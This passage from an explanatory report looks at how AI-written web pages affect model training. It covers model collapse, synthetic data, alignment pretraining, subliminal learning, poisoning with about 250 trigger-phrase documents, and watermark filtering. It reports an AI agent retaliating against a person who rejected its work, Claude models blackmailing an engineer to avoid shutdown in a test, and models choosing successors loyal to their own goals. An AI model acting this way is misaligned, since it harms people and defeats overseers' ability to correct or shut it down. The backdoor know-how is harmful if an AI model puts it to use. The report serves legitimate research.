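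Most of the theory also assumes a simpler structure than the web has. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) objects that formal analyses follow a single chain, in which model A trains model B and B trains C, while on the web thousands of models add to and learn from a shared pool. Mixing could spread one model's errors to all the others, but it could also help, since a case that one model has lost may survive in another's output. Dolezal and colleagues treat this as an open question.

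A similar loop can form without any training. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "epistemic recursion" for agents reading AI-written pages to write more of them. The second agent that rewords the parking article from the hobbyist's feed is a small example.

### Why developers train on synthetic text anyway

Developers deliberately generate a great deal of AI text for training, although some researchers worry about such text on the web. One common method is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites a real web page, for instance as questions and answers. Because the facts come from the original page, the new text is less likely to become inaccurate. *RePro* (2025) uses faithful rewriting to get more out of human-written web text, since the supply is running short and standard filters discard much of it.

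Writing a whole training set from scratch is harder. *It's All Training* (2026) treats this as a separate category and notes that Microsoft relied heavily on synthetic text for its Phi models but brought back selected web pages for later versions. The paper proposes a fully synthetic recipe with many kinds of task, because a single template produces too little variety.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of large-scale training on synthetic data doesn't necessarily make a model worse, and that some kinds of synthetic data, mixed with natural text, can improve it substantially. However, synthetic text in the style of a textbook did produce patterns resembling model collapse.

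Style may explain some of the advantage of rephrased text, but not all of it. *BeyondWeb* (2025) estimates that less than 2.7% of web text is conversation, although people mostly want conversation from a chatbot. Raising the share of conversation in the training data from 3.67% to 50% improved results by up to 0.9 percentage points, with most of the gain reached by 20%.

Models can even improve by training on their own output. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026), base models (models that have had no further training as assistants) generated text without a prompt and then trained on it. They improved steadily on two tests of reasoning and common sense. On a mathematics test, the most random of the three synthetic texts produced a large early gain that then faded. These experiments covered only one round of generation and training, so they don't contradict the results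 of experiments that run for ten rounds.

When developers generate training text themselves, their most important advantage is that they can check it. A developer might ask a model for ten solutions to a mathematics problem with a known answer and keep only the correct ones, or run each generated program to see whether it works. The check adds information that the model's output alone didn't contain, so training on the output that passes can make the next model better than the one that wrote it.

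Developers who generate their own training text know which model wrote each text, from what source and with what instructions. They can limit the generated text's share of the training set, keep real text alongside it, and remove the whole batch if a test shows that it harmed the model.

A developer who collects the parking article from the web can do little of this. Nobody checked the charges, and the page may not indicate that an AI wrote it. The crawl may also contain the second agent's reworded copy, with the same mistakes. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that earlier studies of collapse describe how it develops but don't give developers a way to decide whether an unlabelled collection of text is safe to use. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) proves that cleaning data and watermarking can help in some theoretical settings and fail in others.

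People filter AI text on the web to some extent, by deleting output they dislike and linking to pages they find useful. But they don't always select for accuracy, and an article can earn money from search visitors even if its figures are wrong. In the Common Crawl sample that He, Govindan and colleagues studied, 79.6% of mostly AI-written sites had a clear financial incentive, such as advertising or a service to sell, compared with 59.9% of other sites.

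### What has happened to models in use

Models have kept improving since AI text began to spread across the web in late 2022, including models trained on later crawls. This makes an imminent general breakdown unlikely. AI text could still be doing some harm, since developers were also using more computing power, better filters and more checked synthetic data, which could easily hide a small loss in quality.

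The web text that developers collect has changed. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages were on average 33% more similar to each other in meaning than human-written ones, and that similarity across the web rose with the share of AI text. They didn't find a significant fall in factual accuracy or variety of style. Pew found that some habits of AI writing had spread. Em dashes, for example, were about twice as common on recently published pages as in 2023. These changes affect the text that future models will be trained on, but they don't show that training on it has already made any model worse.

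There seems to be no well-documented case of a commercial model deteriorating because of AI text from the web. Researchers have produced model collapse in controlled experiments, mostly with small models and little or no real data after the first generation. Outsiders would have trouble detecting milder degradation in a commercial model, because developers rarely publish their training data and standard tests concentrate on common knowledge and skills. A model could score higher on all of these tests while becoming less accurate on obscure subjects, such as carers' parking exemptions.

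The most direct evidence would come from training two large models on data that differs only in whether it includes recent AI-written pages, then testing both on rare and common facts. Such comparisons are expensive, and few, if any, are public. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) uses a similar method. It projects that with enough computing power, models trained on raw Common Crawl text would overtake those trained on filtered text. This doesn't establish that developers can ignore bad pages, because the text in that study dates from before 2023 and probably contains very little AI writing. Overtaking would also take an enormous amount of computing, up to about 10³⁰ operations, and filtering would still matter for anyone with less, according to the paper.

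## What models learn from agent-written pages, and whether provenance can filter them

Training on agent-written pages could change a model's behavior without reducing its accuracy. The model might learn how an AI is expected to act from pages that describe AIs, or pick up traits of the model that wrote a page. Somebody might also plant pages to change what later models do. Researchers have produced each of these effects in experiments, though some of the experiments are much closer than others to training on an ordinary web crawl.

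### Text about how AIs behave

Crawlers can collect the text about MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh, including the agent's own posts, Shambaugh's account, news articles and many comments. A model trained on enough stories like this might learn that AI agents retaliate when people reject their work, and then retaliate itself when somebody tells it that it is an AI agent.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this idea by training four language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and read about 550 billion tokens, mostly from the web. They differed in what they read about AI:

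- The baseline model read the ordinary mix.
- For the filtered model, a blocklist removed documents about AI and about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This took out about 9% of the text.
- The bad-AI model read the ordinary mix plus about 1% of invented documents in which an AI chooses a harmful action.
- The good-AI model read the ordinary mix plus about 1% of invented documents in which an AI turns such an action down.

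The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of short scenarios with two options. In one, the model designs its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option, the one that served the AI's own ends against the wishes of the people in charge:

| Model | Scenarios that the invented documents covered | Scenarios that they did not cover |
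|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Bad-AI | 51% | 40% |
| Good-AI | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had by far the largest effect, which carried over to scenarios that none of them covered. The bad documents raised the rate only slightly, and only where they matched the test. Training was too expensive for the researchers to repeat, so small gaps, such as the one between 45% and 51%, could partly be chance.

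All four models then went through the same training as assistants. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the baseline model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the good-AI model. Surprisingly, the bad-AI model was also better aligned than the baseline after this training. Tice and colleagues suggest that misaligned behaviour may be easier to train away when a model's early training included many examples of it.

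The invented documents were very unlike an ordinary crawl. There were about 7.5 million of each kind, or roughly 2,800 per scenario. The hobbyist's agent would have to publish about six million parking articles to produce as much text, and none would describe an AI making a choice. The model trained on filtered data provides better evidence about the web, because the text removed from its training data was real. But the blocklist removed neutral writing about AI along with the alarming stories, so it isn't clear which made the difference.

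*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier fictional test in which Anthropic's Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers think this happened because safety training had not prepared the models for such situations, so the models fell back on what they had learned about AIs from general text, most likely from science fiction. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a similar test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

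To change those expectations, the researchers trained models further on AI-written fictional stories about AIs behaving well and AI-written documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why. Together these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In one set of experiments, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although the stories were not about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later training by trial and reward. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories mattered.

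Those 12,000 stories contain about 30 million tokens, less than a hundredth of what Tice and colleagues added. Timing probably helps explain why so little was enough. Anthropic trained on the stories after the main training run, and Tice and colleagues found that good documents worked nearly as well when far fewer were added at the very end. Crawled pages are spread through the whole run, and nobody has chosen them to set an example.

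Most agent-written pages probably have little influence of this kind, because they aren't about AIs. The exceptions are pages where an agent is visibly acting as an agent, such as a Moltbook post about its operator or a reply that opens with a notice that an AI is answering. EU disclosure rules should make such notices more common.

### Traits carried in unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a preference through text that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

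1. The researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They throw away every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tune a student, which is a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

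The student names cats more often than before, even though the teacher's output it was trained on contained only numbers. Cloud and colleagues' mathematical explanation depends on teacher and student starting from the same weights. Under certain conditions, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output then moves its weights towards the teacher's, so the student picks up the preference for cats along with the teacher's other traits. They found no transfer between models with independent starting weights.

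A shared starting point now seems very helpful but not essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of experiments with small models. They counted a student as affected if it favoured the animal more than every student in a comparison group did. In one family of models, 97% of students were affected when the teacher was the same model, and the typical affected student became 35.3 percentage points more likely to name the animal. When the teacher had different starting weights and had read its training text in a different order, 19% were affected, typically by 0.8 points.

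*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a reason why a copy of a teacher model can easily pick up the teacher's trait from text unrelated to that trait, while another model mostly can't. A trait corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity, and part of that direction is specific to the model, so the signal it leaves in the text is partly specific to the model too.

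Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended heavily on the prompt. In one case, a student model named wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same standard opening instruction as the fine-tuning, but in only 13% without that instruction. They saw transfer when they trained a small add-on to the model, a common way to save money, but not when they adjusted all its weights. Tang and colleagues got transfer when they adjusted all the weights of a small model, so the add-on can't be the whole explanation.

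*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that preferences can also transfer through more natural text than numbers, including summaries, but very unevenly. A preference for whales passed through summaries almost every time, while a preference for giraffes never did. The paper also presents a method that found and blocked the transfer in its tests without making the student model worse at the task.

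A web crawl lacks most of the conditions that make these experiments work. One teacher model with one strong preference writes all the examples in the laboratory, whereas thousands of agents with different models and instructions write alongside people on the web. A developer training a large new model also usually starts from random weights. A quirk of the hobbyist's agent is therefore very unlikely to reach a new model through the parking article.

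The risk is greater for a company that downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on forum posts by agents running on that same model. The company couldn't find the problem by reading the posts, because nothing in the words looks wrong. It would need to know which model wrote each post, so a label with only the words "AI-generated" wouldn't be enough.

### Planted documents

An attacker may need very little text to influence a model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added a few documents designed to make a model misbehave whenever a certain phrase appeared, and found that about 250 were enough at every model size. The largest models were trained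 on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data.

If an attacker needs roughly the same number of pages whatever the model's size, being larger does not protect a model. Many people had assumed it would, because they thought an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training text. Operators can easily publish 250 pages, and the network of 18 sites with a shared advertising account had published far more than that.

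The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, whereas an attacker on the web would have to get them through a crawl, deduplication and a quality filter. The misbehaviour in the main experiment was only a burst of nonsense. In a related test, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

Ordinary mistakes also affect a model differently from a planted document. If the hobbyist's agent gets the parking charges wrong in 250 articles, other pages about parking may contradict them. An attacker's invented phrase probably appears nowhere else, so no other text corrects what the model learns about it.

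### Four ways to use a mark

Suppose a developer's crawl contains 1,000 pages. Agents wrote 400 of them, and 100 of those carry a mark the developer can read, such as a watermark, a Content Credential or a label in the page's code.

Few of the marks might be readable, for several reasons. Some agents run on models that add none, and the EU doesn't require marks on output that passes only between machines. Crawlers often discard labels in a page's code, so the developer would have to look for them before that happens. Anthropic restricts access to its watermark detector, and a rival that wants to clean its training data doesn't qualify. Anthropic could search its own crawls for Claude's watermark, but not for other companies' marks.

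The developer has four main options:

| Option | Agent-written share of the training text | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the marked pages | 300 of 900, or 33% | Loses good pages along with bad ones |
| Count each marked page as a quarter of a page | 325 of 925, or 35% | Changes little |
| Keep the marked pages with a label | 400 of 1,000, or 40% | The other 300 have no label |
| Use only archives from before 2022 | Close to zero | Contains nothing about later events |

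Dropping the marked pages lowers the agent-written share only from 40% to 33%. To get it down to 10%, the developer would have to find and remove 333 of the 400 agent-written pages, more than three times the number with readable marks.

The agent-written pages that remain after marked ones are removed could also be worse on average. Marks are more likely on pages whose operators and developers follow the rules, and less likely on fake local news sites. If 60 of 100 marked pages are accurate but only 120 of 300 unmarked ones are, then 45% of all the agent-written pages are accurate before filtering and 40% afterwards. The filter would remove the watermarked translation of the hobbyist's Portuguese essay but keep most planted documents, since attackers have good reason to avoid marks.

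When a developer isn't sure what a mark shows, it makes sense to lower the weight of marked pages so that the model trains on them less often. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of the 600 human-written pages, dropping every flagged page loses six of them, while lowering their weight keeps some of their value. The developer can also train small models with different weights and compare the results.

### Keeping a page with its label

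The third option is to keep the page in the training data and label it with its source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tested a simple version, which puts each document's web address before its text during most of the training. The address helps the model distinguish a joke about a company's chief executive from a financial report about the same person. Users can also steer the finished model by putting a suitable address before their request. In principle, a developer could use this method to let a model learn the facts in agents' articles without copying their style.

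The evidence on labels is mixed. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with web addresses did as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary one after 100 billion, but that labels for quality or topic did not noticeably speed up training. *MAPLE* (2026) found a modest but consistent benefit from keeping the geographic origin of news articles. But *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used artificial languages, found that models trained with labels were worse at working out what kind of text they were dealing with when a prompt was short and had no label.

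None of these experiments tested a label for AI authorship. Such a label may be less useful than a web address, because "agent-written" covers everything from a careful council report to spam, while an address identifies one site. Labels could also backfire if most pages labelled as AI-written are careless, because a model might learn that AIs write this way and do the same when told it is an AI. Tice and colleagues' results make that plausible, but their experiments were about harmful choices, not careless writing.

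A label also affects only the pages that have one. The model would treat the other 300 agent-written pages in the example as ordinary web text, and might even learn to associate unlabelled text with human authors.

### Archives from before 2022

An archive from before 2022 needs no provenance marks because it predates ChatGPT and contains very little AI writing, but it also contains nothing about later events such as the council's vote. Developers can add newer pages from sources they trust, though they then need another way to judge those pages.

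Training on older text doesn't solve the problem of how models expect AIs to behave. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that science fiction contributes to the problem, and that fiction is much older than ChatGPT. The main web collection that Tice and colleagues used, DCLM, comes from Common Crawl pages saved before 2023, but the baseline model trained on it chose the misaligned option 45% of the time.

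### Watermark traces in the new model

A model trained on watermarked pages may show signs of it. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) had one model write 100,000 practice questions and answers with a green-and-red watermark. They mixed these with unmarked examples in various proportions and fine-tuned a second model on each mixture.

The second model picks up some of the first one's word choices. If the watermark made the first model more likely to write "raise" after "voted to", the second will be slightly more likely to do so too. This bias is usually too weak to detect in the second model's ordinary writing, so the researchers used a more sensitive test. They fed the second model watermarked text from the first, recorded the word it rated most likely at each point, and counted how many of those words were green. As in an ordinary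 watermark test, they counted repeated phrases only once to avoid false alarms.

Even a very small bias is detectable in a large sample. In this experiment, a quarter of the vocabulary was green at each step, so a model never exposed to the watermark should predict green words about 25% of the time. Over 225,000 predictions, such a model would reach 25.4% by chance less than once in 100,000 tests.

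With full access to the second model, Sander and colleagues could detect the watermark at that level of confidence when only 5% of the fine-tuning text carried it. When they could only send the model questions and read its answers, they needed about 10%. Fine-tuning the model again on human-written text weakened the evidence considerably but didn't erase it.

The strength of the traces also depends on how the watermark works. They were very strong when each word's colour depended on one preceding token, but in a short test they almost disappeared when it depended on four, the number SynthID-Text uses in its published form. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a later experiment at Meta. The researchers trained a small model on about 2,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems and found clear traces of three watermarks, including a version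 of SynthID-Text that uses the three preceding tokens. They scored over a million predictions, far more than in the short test.

*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that a model can learn to watermark its own writing but loses the ability after fine-tuning on normal text. The traces in the 2024 study probably lasted longer because that study's test could detect a much weaker signal. *Watermark Basins* (2026) develops a test for models that outsiders can access only by sending prompts. A negative result from this test applies only to the subject area tested.

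The most direct use for a developer would be to test its new model for its own watermark, which would show whether much of its earlier models' output had got into the training text. The test couldn't identify which pages were responsible. None of these studies tested a model trained from scratch on a whole crawl, where each company's marked text would be a small part of trillions of tokens.

A company could also use the test to accuse a rival of copying. A positive result would be good evidence that the rival's model had learned from watermarked text, but the rival might have collected that text innocently from parking articles and forum posts. That defence will become more believable as more of the web carries watermarks.

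### What developers filter, and what is worth keeping

Developers have published more detail about how they mark text than about how they use those marks in training. Anthropic gives EU law as its reason for watermarking Claude's text and doesn't mention training data. The TextSeal paper lists preventing a model from training on its own output as one use of a watermark, but that doesn't show that Meta filters its data this way. The basic filters for Olmo 3 don't screen for AI writing. Companies may well do more than they disclose.

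There is a good case against removing all AI-written text, even if a developer could find it. In both sets of experiments, the documents that improved behaviour most were AI-written. Tice and colleagues got much better results by adding good examples than by removing text about AI, and they point out that the filtered model's training data contained almost no examples of an AI facing a serious choice. A model trained without any text about deception may also fail to recognise it.

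This argument supports good documents more than it supports agents' blogs. A developer that wants stories about well-behaved AIs can generate them, check them and choose when the model reads them, as Anthropic did, so it doesn't need to rely on a crawl for them. The good examples also lowered the scores of Tice and colleagues' models on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points on average.

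The better reason to keep agents' pages is that some contain facts no other page has. If no reporter covered the council's vote, the parking article may be the only readable account of it, and drivers who ask a model trained without that article may still get the old charges.
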